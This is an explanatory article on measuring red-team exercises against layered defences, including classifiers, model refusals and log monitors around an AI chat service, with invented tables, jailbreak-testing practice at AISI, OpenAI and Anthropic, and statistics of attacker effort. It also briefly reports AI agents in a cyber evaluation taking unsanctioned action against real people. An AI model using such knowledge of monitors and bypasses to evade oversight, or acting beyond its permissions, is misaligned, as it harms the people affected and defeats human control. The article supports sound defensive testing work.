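# Red-team exercises that measure attacker effort, catch rates and time to detection in layered defences

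## What do these exercises measure, and why measure each layer?

A red-team exercise is a staged attack on a system, carried out with its owner's permission. The red team tries to do something the defences exist to prevent, such as copying customer records out of a company's network or getting an AI model to give instructions that its developer has forbidden. The exercise commonly produces a statement of whether the red team succeeded and a list of the weaknesses it used. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) surveyed how researchers evaluate cyber defences and found that the literature on red teaming and penetration testing (hired attackers searching a product or network for security flaws) provides lists of specific weaknesses, which help with repairs, but no measure for comparing one defence with another.

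If an exercise reports only whether a defence was broken, one that failed on the third try gets the same result as one that failed on the three-thousandth, and a break-in that the defenders noticed within an hour counts the same as one they never noticed. A result of "not broken" is even harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the red team stopped too soon.

An exercise can instead record three quantities: how many attempts the attacker needs to get past each protective measure, what share of the attempts each measure catches, and how long a successful break-in goes unnoticed. These measurements have mostly developed separately. Iannacone and Bridges describe how intrusion-detection researchers compute accuracy statistics on collections of labelled attacks, while organisers of security competitions score time to detection and concrete damage, such as how long a server was offline.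 They point out that the usual accuracy statistics are no higher when an attack is caught early.

A buyer can ask for several of these figures at once. Keynote slides by Sanders describe a messaging system that was required to detect 95% of large-scale attacks within 10 minutes and 99% within four hours, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It also had to prevent 95% of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours, and to keep every critical function running under sustained attack by a red team with three months of planning. The requirement shows what a measurable claim about a defence looks like, though it is not evidence that any system met it.

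### The terms

A *defence stack* is all the protective measures around one system, in the order in which they act. Each measure is a *layer*. A *preventive layer* can stop an attempt before it achieves its aim. A *detective layer* notices an attempt or a bypass, often afterwards, and raises an alert. For example, a locked door is preventive and a camera in the corridor is detective. The camera is of little use if nobody comes when a burglar walks past it. Gregoire makes a similar point about nuclear sites in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, where barriers detect or delay an intruder and both functions need a response.

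An *attempt* is one try by the red team at a prohibited goal, counted by a rule that the organisers fix before the exercise. They need the rule because ten rewordings of one question could otherwise count as one attempt or ten. An attempt *passes a layer* when it gets beyond that layer, even if a later layer stops it. It is a *full bypass* when it gets past every preventive layer and achieves the prohibited goal. In tests of AI models, the most valuable thing an attacker can find is a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable method that gets a model to answer many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

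A layer's *catch rate* is the share of the attempts reaching it that it blocks or flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate activity that it wrongly blocks or flags. The two should be reported together, because a layer that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. Iannacone and Bridges report that the evaluators in a 1998 intrusion-detection project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, counted false alarms per day instead of giving a false-positive rate. The evaluators wanted to show how much of analysts' time the alarms took, and they judged that hundreds of false alarms a day made a system almost unusable however many attacks it detected.

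*Time to detection* runs from a full bypass to the moment the defenders notice it, and the organisers have to define both moments in advance. Companies measure it differently. In an example from Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, a red team gains a foothold in a network and downloads more software. The clock starts when the download command runs and stops when an actionable alert is raised. Running that command is a step towards the attacker's goal, so the resulting time is not directly comparable with one measured from a full bypass. Measurements of the time until the adversary's success also vary with the definition of success, according to an entry on that metric in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

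Sometimes the exercise ends before anyone notices a bypass. That bypass is then a *censored observation*, meaning that only a lower bound on its time to detection is known. Effort can also be censored when a red team stops work before passing a layer.

### An invented exercise

The following exercise and its numbers are invented. A company offers the public an AI model through a chat service. An input classifier, a small separate model, reads each request and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Requests that pass go to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse prohibited requests. An output classifier then reads the model's answer before the user sees it. A monitor later checks the logs of finished conversations and alerts staff to suspicious ones. The red team makes 1,000 attempts.

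| Layer | Kind | Attempts reaching it | Blocked, refused or flagged | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Preventive | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Model's own refusal | Preventive | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Output classifier | Preventive | 60 | 54 | 6 full bypasses |
| Monitor | Detective | 6 full bypasses | 4 | 2 still unnoticed |

The organisers also note when the staff learned of each full bypass.

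| Full bypass | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| A | 2 hours |
| B | 5 hours |
| C | 9 hours |
| D | 30 hours |
| E | More than 14 days (censored) |
| F | More than 14 days (censored) |

The output classifier faced only 60 attempts, as the third column of the first table shows, so its catch rate is a share of those 60 and not of the 1,000 attempts at the start of the exercise. Nobody knows whether the monitor would have found bypasses E and F on day 15 or never. Dropping them from the record would leave only the bypasses that the monitor found quickly.

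This log contains only attacks, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. It also doesn't show whether the red team found six unrelated ways through or used one universal jailbreak six times, which would be much worse for the company.

### Where the ideas come from

Layered defence began as a military idea. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces it in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who breached the front line could still be stopped. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling, and ended with a "last ditch" device that would have wrecked the reactor to save the people running it. According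 to Wellock, the first nuclear use of "defense in depth" appears to have been in 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied the term to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

The reasoning behind defence in depth slightly predates the term. A 1957 commission report, which the NRC (2016) quotes, argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached". Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the term has not always been used or defined consistently.

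One of the fuller versions of layered defence is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It sets out five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The levels are sound design, control of abnormal operation and detection of failures, safety systems, management of severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. Preventing accidents takes priority over limiting the damage. The advisory group considers it key that the levels are independent, and warns that fire, flooding or an earthquake can impair several at once.

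The best-known picture of layered defences is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a sketch he made with the nuclear engineer John Wreathall in 1987. Rob Lee suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and the simplified drawing that made the model famous appeared in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors. Each defensive layer is a slice of cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm, but a hazard gets through and causes harm when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

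Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can lie dormant for years before they combine with something else. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model, but report that critics find it too simple and too general. It is also harder to apply to security, because Reason was writing about accidents, in which the holes line up by bad luck, whereas an attacker searches for them and can keep trying.

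In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure systems, and added two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. "Work factor" was the effort that a protection demands of an attacker, and "compromise recording" was the keeping of records of attacks that the system failed to block. They doubted the first because attackers of the time often got in through flaws that seemed to need no systematic trial and error, and the second because an intruder who could alter data might also alter the record. Smith (2012) reviews both principles and thinks that most practitioners now accept them, and that logging has become essential to every secure system.

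Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood returned to work factor in "Adversary work factor as a metric for information assurance", a paper for a September 2000 workshop in Ireland (listed in dblp's bibliographic record, *NSPW 2000*). They hypothesised that work factor is "a quantifiable metric that yields valuable insights" into a complex system's strengths and weaknesses. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* quotes this hypothesis and draws a comparison with safes, which Underwriters Laboratories rates by how long they must withstand a burglary attempt, so that buyers can choose accordingly.

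Attacker effort has proved harder to measure for software than for steel. Smith notes that work factors for different kinds of weakness often cannot be compared, because guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error but take quite different effort. Likewise, for the layers of an AI service, twenty attempts to get past an input classifier and twenty to get past the model's refusal may not take equal work.

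Meanwhile, DARPA was trying to test layered defence by experiment. Kewley and Bouchard (2001), in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary*, describe trials that each began with a carefully formulated hypothesis, which red teams often helped to test. Johnson and Benzinger (2000), in *Layering Boundary Protections*, report on a trial in which researchers built a system's boundary control in layers. The results tended to confirm that layers have a cumulative effect against outside attack. But they added that attackers can often go around the layers or avoid them, and that their data gave the hypothesis only limited corroboration. Their caution seems right, since this was a single experiment on a purpose-built system.

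Interest in attacker effort continued. Sandia's *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008) shows that the US national laboratory's red-team metrics course included a category of metrics for the capability and commitment an attack requires. Slides by Stolfo (2014) list the adversary's effort and cost to penetrate layers among the things worth measuring.

### Why one result for the whole stack is not enough

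Suppose the company in the invented exercise had published only its total of six full bypasses in 1,000 attempts. A second invented service has the same arrangement of layers. Its input classifier blocks 10 of 1,000 attempts, its model refuses 30 of the remaining 990, and its output classifier blocks 954 of the remaining 960. Six attempts get through there too, so a reader who saw only the two totals would call the services equally safe.

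The two services are not equally safe if the output classifier breaks down. If the attacks stay the same, 60 attempts in 1,000 now get past the first service's remaining preventive layers, and 960 get past the second's. The second company has one layer that works and two that stop very few attacks, which it could not have learned from a whole-stack test. The weak layers are an example of what Reason calls a latent condition, a weakness that causes no harm as long as the next layer holds. A company that wants to remove a classifier to save money, or replace the model with a newer one, also needs to know how many attacks that layer was stopping.

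In nuclear practice, the IAEA's advisory group says that having several elements of defence does not justify continued operation when one of them is absent. An operator can follow this rule only if it knows which layers are working.

The monitor prevents nothing, so the count of full bypasses would still be six if someone had switched it off before the exercise. But the company is in a very different position after bypass A, which the staff knew about in two hours, than after bypass E.

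The whole-stack count is still needed. If an attacker finds a way around a layer, as Johnson and Benzinger warned, those attempts don't count towards that layer's catch rate, which stays as high as before while full bypasses rise. The counts for each layer also don't show how that layer would perform alongside different ones. The output classifier in the first service received only the 60 attempts that two earlier layers had let through. Because every attempt had to start at the first layer, the exercise can't show how the classifier would have handled the other 940, or whether it tends to fail on the same attempts as the layers before it.

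## How is an exercise set up so that every layer gets its own figures?

When an early layer blocks an attempt, the red team can't see what the later layers would have done with it. Making more attempts is a poor remedy. In the invented exercise, only 60 of every 1,000 attempts reach the output classifier, so the red team would need nearly 17,000 attempts to test it on 1,000. Those 1,000 would also be unrepresentative, because the two earlier layers would already have removed everything they could recognise.

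Organisers can get round this by running the exercise in several versions, called *arms* as in a clinical trial, with different layers working in each. The arms estimate different things and differ in cost, and few organisations will want to pay for all of them.

### The arms

In the full-stack arm, every layer is on and the testers attack the service as an outsider would. This is the only arm that directly estimates how often an attempt becomes a full bypass. It also gives each layer's catch rate on whatever the earlier layers let through, though so few attempts reach the later layers that their figures are imprecise. This arm is also the most likely to reveal a way around the layers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found configuration faults that let malicious content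 in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the moderation classifier alone would probably have missed these faults, because the classifier had no chance to flag the content.

Switching off one layer at a time shows how many attempts only that layer stops. This takes an extra test arm for every layer, and the result is misleading when layers overlap. Suppose a stack has only two layers and both catch the same 900 of 1,000 attempts. Switching off either one changes nothing, so each looks worthless, but switching off both lets another 900 attempts succeed. Switching off layers in pairs would reveal the overlap, but four preventive layers make six pairs, and each pair needs its own arm.

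A layer tested alone faces every attempt, including those that earlier layers normally remove. This test needs fewer attempts because all of them reach the layer, and it suits a company that is choosing between two classifiers. But the resulting catch rate may not hold inside the stack. Suppose an input classifier would block 700 of 1,000 attempts, and the output classifier, tested alone, catches 693 of those 700 and 270 of the other 300. Its catch rate alone is 96%. Behind the input classifier, it faces only the 300 and catches 90% of them, so it misses one attempt in ten instead of fewer than one in 25. Testing an output classifier alone also requires a *helpful-only* model, a variant from which the developer has removed the tendency to refuse, because refusals leave the classifier with no harmful answers to catch.

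Organisers can also start the testers behind a layer they have not passed, for example by giving them a staff account on a network they could not break into. That shows how the remaining layers perform once the first has failed, and it saves weeks of work. The test of the later layers is somewhat artificial, though, because the testers leave none of the traces of a real break-in, such as a run of failed logins, that might alert the defenders. The organisers should not count anything the team achieves from there as a full bypass.

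Another option is to have every layer score every attempt, while only some layers may block. For example, the input classifier records that it would have blocked a request, but the request still goes to a helpful-only model, and the output classifier scores the answer. One set of attempts then gives a catch rate for each classifier and shows which attempts get past both. Some services already combine layers that block with layers that only score. Anthropic describes real-time classifiers that block, backed by more powerful offline classifiers that identify possible jailbreaks.

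Silent scoring probably overstates a layer's catch rate, because testers have no reason to work around a layer that never blocks them. The problem is worse in long conversations. If the layer had blocked the third message, the attacker would have written a different fourth one, and nobody knows what it would have said. Silent scoring also makes the model produce many prohibited answers, which the organisers then have to store securely.

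An arm with no defences measures what the testers and the model can do together. If 200 of the 1,000 attempts would have failed against an unprotected model, perhaps because the model did not know the answer, a layer that blocked those 200 prevented no harm. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The helpful-only variants also let the testers score harmful output precisely. This arm does not measure any layer's performance, and it needs the strictest containment.

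If a company can afford two arms, the best choice is probably to have live testers attack the full stack, then replay their attempts in a silent-scoring arm. This partly answers the objection to silent scoring, because the testers aimed those attempts at a working stack. However, testers whom the input classifier keeps stopping still get little practice against the output classifier.

### What the testers can see

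OpenAI gave testers at AISI extensive access in work that the two organisations began in May 2025. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks against the biological misuse safeguards in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance. They could also read the safety monitors' chain of thought, which is the reasoning a monitoring model writes before giving its verdict. OpenAI selectively disabled some mitigations and enforcement so that the testers could probe parts of the system separately, as in the switch-off arm described above.

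Anthropic similarly let its testers see classifier scores as they worked, along with details of the safeguards' architecture and a list of known vulnerabilities.

Access of this kind speeds up the search for weaknesses, but OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have these resources and would find some of the failures AISI found much harder to discover. If a privileged team needs 50 attempts to pass a layer, an equally skilled outsider will probably need more. To measure the outsider's effort, a company should give a second group of testers only what a customer sees. It also has to decide in advance whether a refusal shows which layer produced it, since an attacker who knows that can work on one layer at a time.

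OpenAI also switched off account bans for AISI's testers. By the end of the collaboration, according to OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak against the full moderation stack took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags. The company infers that usage monitoring would probably have detected a malicious person doing the same work and eventually led to a ban. That is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed in a test with bans disabled. Organisers can estimate when a ban would have come by treating it as one more silent layer. They leave the account open, keep counting its flags, and log the attempt that would have triggered the ban. This still doesn't show what a banned attacker would do next, such as opening another account.

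The safeguards kept changing during this work. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI probed again, with meetings roughly every week and more than a dozen vulnerability reports. That was sensible for improving the product, but it makes measurement harder. Attempts made in May and in July faced different stacks, so pooling them would not give the catch rate of any single version. The organisers should either freeze the stack while an arm runs or log the version of every layer.

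### Leg-ups in tests of banks

Large European financial firms must undergo red-team tests under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which is in force, sets the detailed rules. It follows the method of the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) handbook for such tests. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* reports that the ECB uses this framework for the mandatory tests of the significant banks it supervises. Testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks and try to reach agreed objectives called flags.

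A team that cannot get past the outer defences would spend all 12 weeks there, and the firm would learn nothing about the other layers. The rules therefore allow a *leg-up*, help from the firm's test organisers when the testers cannot advance and no reasonable alternative exists. The European Commission divides leg-ups into information and access. The two affect the figures differently, because telling a team where a server is makes a layer easier to pass, while giving it an account on that server removes the layer from the test.

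The testers' plan has to list the leg-ups they may need, with deadlines. According to the ECB, the organisers hand over the planned leg-up if necessary when a milestone deadline arrives. The organisers can also approve extra leg-ups and should log every one.

A logged leg-up provides data on the layer that the team skipped. Suppose the plan allows four weeks for getting into the network and then provides a staff account. If the team is still outside after four weeks, the outer layer has held for at least that long, which is a censored observation. Timing for the next layer starts when the team receives the account. This works best with a deadline fixed in advance. If the organisers instead step in whenever a team looks stuck, they cut short the runs that would have lasted longest, and the usual methods for censored data will underestimate how long the layer holds.

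The log should also give the reason for each leg-up, because the entry "leg-up granted" doesn't show why the team was stuck. The ECB notes that a team may be stuck because it has run out of time or because the firm has successfully protected itself, which are very different findings about a defence.

Tests of this kind are too small to give catch rates. The rules require at least three attack scenarios, and the ECB expects a test about once every three years. A bank can find out which steps its staff noticed and how quickly, but it cannot tell from three scenarios whether a layer stops 70% of attacks or 95%.

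### Attempts, budgets and when to stop

The counting rule has to cover routine cases before they arise. For a chat service, one attempt might be a conversation of at most 20 messages aimed at one goal, with a fresh conversation counting as a new attempt even if the tester pastes in the old text. When software carries out the attacks, the testing framework can enforce such a rule. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, can limit the time, messages, cost and tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) of each run, according to AISI's *Running Evals*.

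Every arm should get the same budget in the same units. If the full-stack arm gets 200 hours of testers' time and the switch-off arm gets 50, testers will find too few bypasses in the second, and the layer that was switched off will look less useful than it is. Budgets can also be too small in every arm. In its work on the capabilities of AI agents, AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changed the results, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do. The same ought to hold when agents are the red team, so a defence may look strong only because the attackers ran out of computing power.

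A budget sets an upper limit on each arm, and a stopping rule can end the arm sooner. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from AISI that ends a test of a language model once the result is precise enough. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true success rate with a probability of 97% (the default). Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen, such as 0.05 (plus or minus 2.5 percentage points). The tool runs each test item repeatedly and applies this check to each item and each group of items. A fallback rule can also end the test if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

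Rare successes are a problem for any such rule, and in a test of safeguards the rare successes are what matter most. After about 70 failures in a row, a simple calculation that starts with all success rates equally likely already gives a 97% interval less than five points wide. But if the true rate is 6 full bypasses in 1,000, as in the invented exercise, about two out of three runs of 70 attempts contain no bypass at all. Testing would usually stop there with a reassuring zero. Optstop's remedy is to multiply the interval's width by five when the measured rate is below 1%. By the same simple calculation the test would then have to go on for about 350 failures, and the chance of having seen no bypass by that point falls to about one in eight. (Optstop's own statistical model is more elaborate, so its stopping points would differ.)

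Pilditch checked the tool by running nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each to the end and noting where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the shortened results differed from the full ones by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge and writing, and the lowest success rate was about 5%, so they did not trigger the tool's extra caution below 1%, which Pilditch tested separately. In a simulation of pass-or-fail results, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so a narrow interval from the tool is weaker evidence than it appears.

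A bigger obstacle for red teams is optstop's assumption that the results could have come in any order. Pilditch warns that the stopping decision may be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or the model drifts during the test. Human attackers adapt all the time. Their 300th attempt builds on the previous 299, and a long run of failures may be preparation for a success. Optstop suits an arm of the exercise that replays saved attempts in random order against defences that stay unchanged. For live testers, it is safer to fix the hours beforehand and record anyone who has not succeeded by the end as a censored observation.

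### Who attacks which arm

Testers improve with practice. If they all attack the full stack in the first week and the stack without its output classifier in the second, they will find more bypasses in the second week even if the classifier does nothing.

The cleanest design assigns each tester at random to a single arm. This takes many testers, because skill varies widely and one exceptional person can decide the result of a small arm. With fewer people, the organisers can have everyone attack every arm in different orders. For arms A, B and C, one group works in the order ABC, the second in BCA and the third in CAB, so each arm comes first, second and third equally often.

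Rotating the order of the arms balances the effect of general practice, but not of specific lessons carried from one arm to the next. A tester who begins with the undefended model learns which requests it can answer and uses that knowledge in the next arm, while one who begins with the full stack may learn very little. Using all six possible orders helps, as does analysing each tester's first arm separately. Anthropic deliberately let its testers carry lessons forward by developing attacks on unprotected models first and then refining them against stronger and stronger defences. This is a good way to find vulnerabilities, but the number of attempts at the last stage is a poor measure of the effort needed when starting there.

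Replaying saved attempts in every arm eliminates learning. It also eliminates adaptation, whereas a real attacker who found a layer missing would change tactics. Replays and live arms therefore measure different things, and each figure in the exercise report should be labelled as replay or live.

### Harmless goals, clocks and secrecy

The prohibited goal should do no damage if the red team achieves it. On a company network, the goal can be to retrieve a planted record of a fictitious customer. The European Commission forbids testers of financial firms from deliberately disrupting critical functions, so they have to show that they could have done harm without doing it. For an AI model, the organisers can declare a harmless subject off limits and see whether testers can extract information about it. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology may ignore the harmless subject, in which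 case the developer has to train the layers to treat it as prohibited. Even then, it may be easier or harder to protect than a dangerous subject. A small comparison on dangerous subjects, with the answers kept secure, would show how far to trust results from the harmless one.

An exercise needs containment even when its goals are harmless. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

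Time to detection is the difference between two timestamps, which often come from different machines. If the testers' clock runs five minutes fast, a bypass at 14:00 is logged as 14:05, and an alert at 14:02 appears to come before the event that caused it. An error of that size hardly matters when a bypass goes unnoticed for days, but it makes the figure useless for automated monitors that react within seconds. All machines should take their time from one source, and the organisers should measure any remaining offset before and after the exercise.

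Someone must also know which activity belongs to the exercise. In tests of financial firms, this is the *control team*, a small group of the firm's own staff who manage the exercise. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), a test manager from the supervising authority must validate the team's membership and any later changes. The testers report to the control team at least once a week. When staff spot something suspicious, the control team is told and can tell whether it is part of the exercise. The team steps in if the response is about to escalate too far. Without such a group, the defenders might call the police about a test, or dismiss a real intruder as part of it.

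The defenders should normally not know about the exercise. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. Under its rules, they learn of the test only after the active phase has ended. A warning makes little difference to an automated classifier but could greatly affect the people who read its alerts. OpenAI's technical staff met AISI's testers about once a week, so their collaboration could not have measured how quickly unsuspecting staff notice a bypass.

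Defenders sometimes discover the testers partway through an exercise. If there is no other way to continue, the rules for financial firms allow the two sides to work together for the rest of the test. In one form of this, "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers, who then resume their attack. The firm can still learn from the test, but detection times from after the discovery belong in a separate group because the defenders already know that someone is there.

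### The record sheet

The European Commission requires the testers to report which flags they reached and missed, which routes worked and failed, and which leg-ups they received. For each step of the attack, the defenders then list the actions they detected, with the matching log entries. Both sides write these reports after the active phase, but to get figures for each layer, somebody has to fill in a record during the exercise, with one sheet per attempt. The right-hand column below shows invented entries for bypass E, which staff had not noticed after 14 days.

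| Field | Entry for bypass E |
|---|---|
| Attempt number, and any earlier attempt it reworks | 412, reworks 398 |
| Tester's code, and position of this arm in the tester's order | T7, first of three |
| Arm, with the layers that block, score silently or are off | Full stack; three layers block, monitor alerts |
| Version of each layer | Input 2.1, model 5.0, output 1.4, monitor 3.2 |
| What the tester knows and sees | Customer's view; refusals do not name the layer |
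| Goal | Stand-in subject 3 |
| Start and end of the attempt, on the common clock | 3 March, 13:20:00 to 14:05:10 |
| Effort | 14 messages, 45 minutes |
| Input classifier: score, threshold, decision | 0.31, 0.50, passed |
| Model: answered or refused | Answered |
| Output classifier: score, threshold, decision | 0.44, 0.50, passed |
| Flags on the account so far, and whether a ban would have come | 9 flags; ban due at 15 |
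| Leg-up: kind, reason, layer affected, time | None |
| Result, and who graded it | Goal achieved; two graders agreed |
| Time of full bypass | 3 March, 14:05:10 |
| Time of detection, by whom or what, and the log entry | None |
| Whether the defenders knew of the exercise | No |
| Last moment at which anyone checked for detection | 17 March, 18:00:00 |
| Why the record ends | Exercise over; time to detection censored |
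| Departures from the plan | None |

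## How is an attacker's effort at each layer counted?

The record sheet for bypass E lists its effort as 14 messages and 45 minutes. Another tester might reach the same goal with 200 messages that a program sends within a minute, and a third with one message after a week of preparation. The third tester's effort is the smallest of the three in messages but the largest in hours.

### Units of effort

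Reliability engineers can state the probability that a machine will run for a given time without failing. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) sought a similar measure for security. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort rather than time alone, because hours in which nobody attacks a system provide no evidence of its resistance. Effort depends on the attacker's education, skill and experience, as well as the time, money and other resources spent. Of their three modelling questions, they ranked combining these factors into one number as the easiest. That was optimistic, and most exercises still record only one or two of the factors.

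Attempts are the easiest unit to count. Defenders can also see them, so the number of attempts affects an attacker's risk of a ban. But a count of attempts leaves out the thinking between them, and an automated try that costs a fraction of a cent counts the same as an expert's best idea.

A count of expert hours includes the time spent thinking, provided the organisers state whose hours they are counting. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) took a figure of about four hours per break-in from an earlier experiment with teams of two, but could not tell whether it meant four hours in total or four hours for each member. Hours also leave out computing power and everything the tester learned before timing began.

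Computing time is a suitable measure of effort when software carries out the attack, but attackers can do more with the same amount every year. A figure in tokens or processor hours therefore means little without the name and version of the attacking model.

Measuring effort in money allows salaries, computing and purchased tools to be added into one total. Iannacone and Bridges do this for defenders, adding up equipment, labour and the damage from attacks in dollars, but they concede that accurate inputs are hard to find. An attacker's costs are probably even harder to estimate, since a student who attacks systems for fun has no hourly rate.

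An attack with two ten-hour steps takes 20 hours, but it requires only the skill needed for the harder step. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) survey methods that break an attacker's goal down into steps. They report that simple rules are enough to combine the steps' cost, time or required skill, but combining probabilities requires extra assumptions, such as that the steps are independent.

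Security evaluators also use a broader notion, attack potential, which the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 defines through the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. Idrees, Roudier and Apvrille (2014), in *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint*, suggest judging it by factors that include knowledge of the particular system, equipment and the "window of opportunity". The last factor reflects that some attacks need long access to the target, which makes detection more likely, while others need much work elsewhere and only brief access. Two attacks that each take 40 hours can therefore differ greatly in how likely defenders are to detect them.

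The safest practice is to log attempts, working hours and computing time separately, note which hours the testers spent in contact with the target, and describe their skill in words. Anyone can then calculate a total cost using stated prices, and readers who disagree with those prices can substitute their own.

### Finding a method and using it

If a method takes *F* hours to find and *c* hours for each use, then *n* successes take *F* + *nc* hours, or *F*/*n* + *c* hours each. For example, if a method takes 200 hours to find and half an hour per use, the first success takes 200.5 hours, but 100 successes average 2.5 hours each. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, with a high *F* and a *c* close to zero.

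An average over the whole log hides how much more effort it takes to find a bypass method than to reuse it. An exercise with six full bypasses in 1,000 attempts might have had its first on attempt 940 and the other five, all using the same method, in the last 60. The overall average of 167 attempts per bypass is far from both the 940 it took to find the method and the average of 12 for each later bypass. The record sheet therefore has a field for the earlier attempt that each attempt reworks.

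The split also matters for deterrence. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that large fixed costs lead attackers to put off developing new exploits (working means of using a software flaw). They predict that mass attackers will prefer to exploit only one flaw per version of a program, and they present evidence from two million attack signatures. If the same holds for AI services, a developer may deter attackers more by quickly disabling each new method, which forces them to spend *F* again, than by making every use slightly slower.

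### The simplest model

Suppose every attempt at a layer has the same probability *p* of passing, whatever happened before. Let *m* be the average number of attempts per pass. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the attacker still needs *m* more on average, so *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one pass within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

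| Barrier in the invented log | Passed / reached | *p* | Average attempts per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 300 / 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Model's own refusal | 60 / 300 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Output classifier | 6 / 60 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All three (full bypass) | 6 / 1,000 | 0.006 | 167 |

The figure of ten for the output classifier counts only attempts that got past the first two layers. Each of those took the attacker about 17 attempts from outside.

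Although the average is 167 attempts, half of all attackers would succeed within about 115 under this model, and more than a third would need over 167. The average is imprecise because it rests on only six bypasses. Even if all 1,000 attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.3%, which corresponds to an average of about 77 to 450 attempts.

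### When some requests are harder than others

If every request has a 0.006 probability of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. Suppose instead that half the requests have a probability of 0.012 and the other half have a probability of zero, perhaps because the model doesn't know the answer. The average is still 0.006, and a log of 1,000 attempts spread evenly over the requests would look much the same. But an attacker who makes 500 attempts at one particular request now succeeds only about 50% of the time, because those attempts are almost certain to succeed if the request is in the first half and can never succeed if it is in the second.

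This makes a big difference to an attacker with a fixed goal but none to one who will accept any prohibited answer, because the second attacker can pick a new request at random for every attempt. Doing so brings the chance of success within 500 attempts back to 95%. The organisers can use the goal field on the record sheet to calculate the two attackers' chances separately.

When requests differ in difficulty, the success rate tends to fall as failures accumulate. Among requests that have already withstood 500 attempts, nearly all are impossible, so attempt 501 has about a 0.003% chance of succeeding, compared with 0.6% at the start. A falling success rate is therefore a reason not to use 1/*p*. However, testers who learn as they go raise the rate, which can hide the fall, so a steady rate doesn't prove that all requests are equally hard.

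In the mixed case, the average number of attempts per success is infinite because half the requests never succeed. Organisers need a summary statistic that works even when some runs would never succeed.

### Runs that end without a success

Eight testers (invented, like the log) each have 40 hours to get past one layer. Four succeed, after 3, 7, 12 and 20 hours. One falls ill after 10 hours, and three are still trying after 40. Averaging the four successes gives 10.5 hours, which is far too low because it leaves out the testers who found the layer hard.

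A *survival curve* uses all eight. It shows the estimated share of testers who have not yet passed the layer at each amount of effort. The standard way to draw one is with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time a tester passes, the estimator multiplies the current share by the fraction of remaining testers who did not pass at that moment.

| Hours worked | Event | Testers still trying just before | Estimated share not yet through |
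|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One passes | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 7 | One passes | 7 | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 |
| 10 | One falls ill (censored) | 6 | 0.75 |
| 12 | One passes | 5 | 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60 |
| 20 | One passes | 4 | 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45 |
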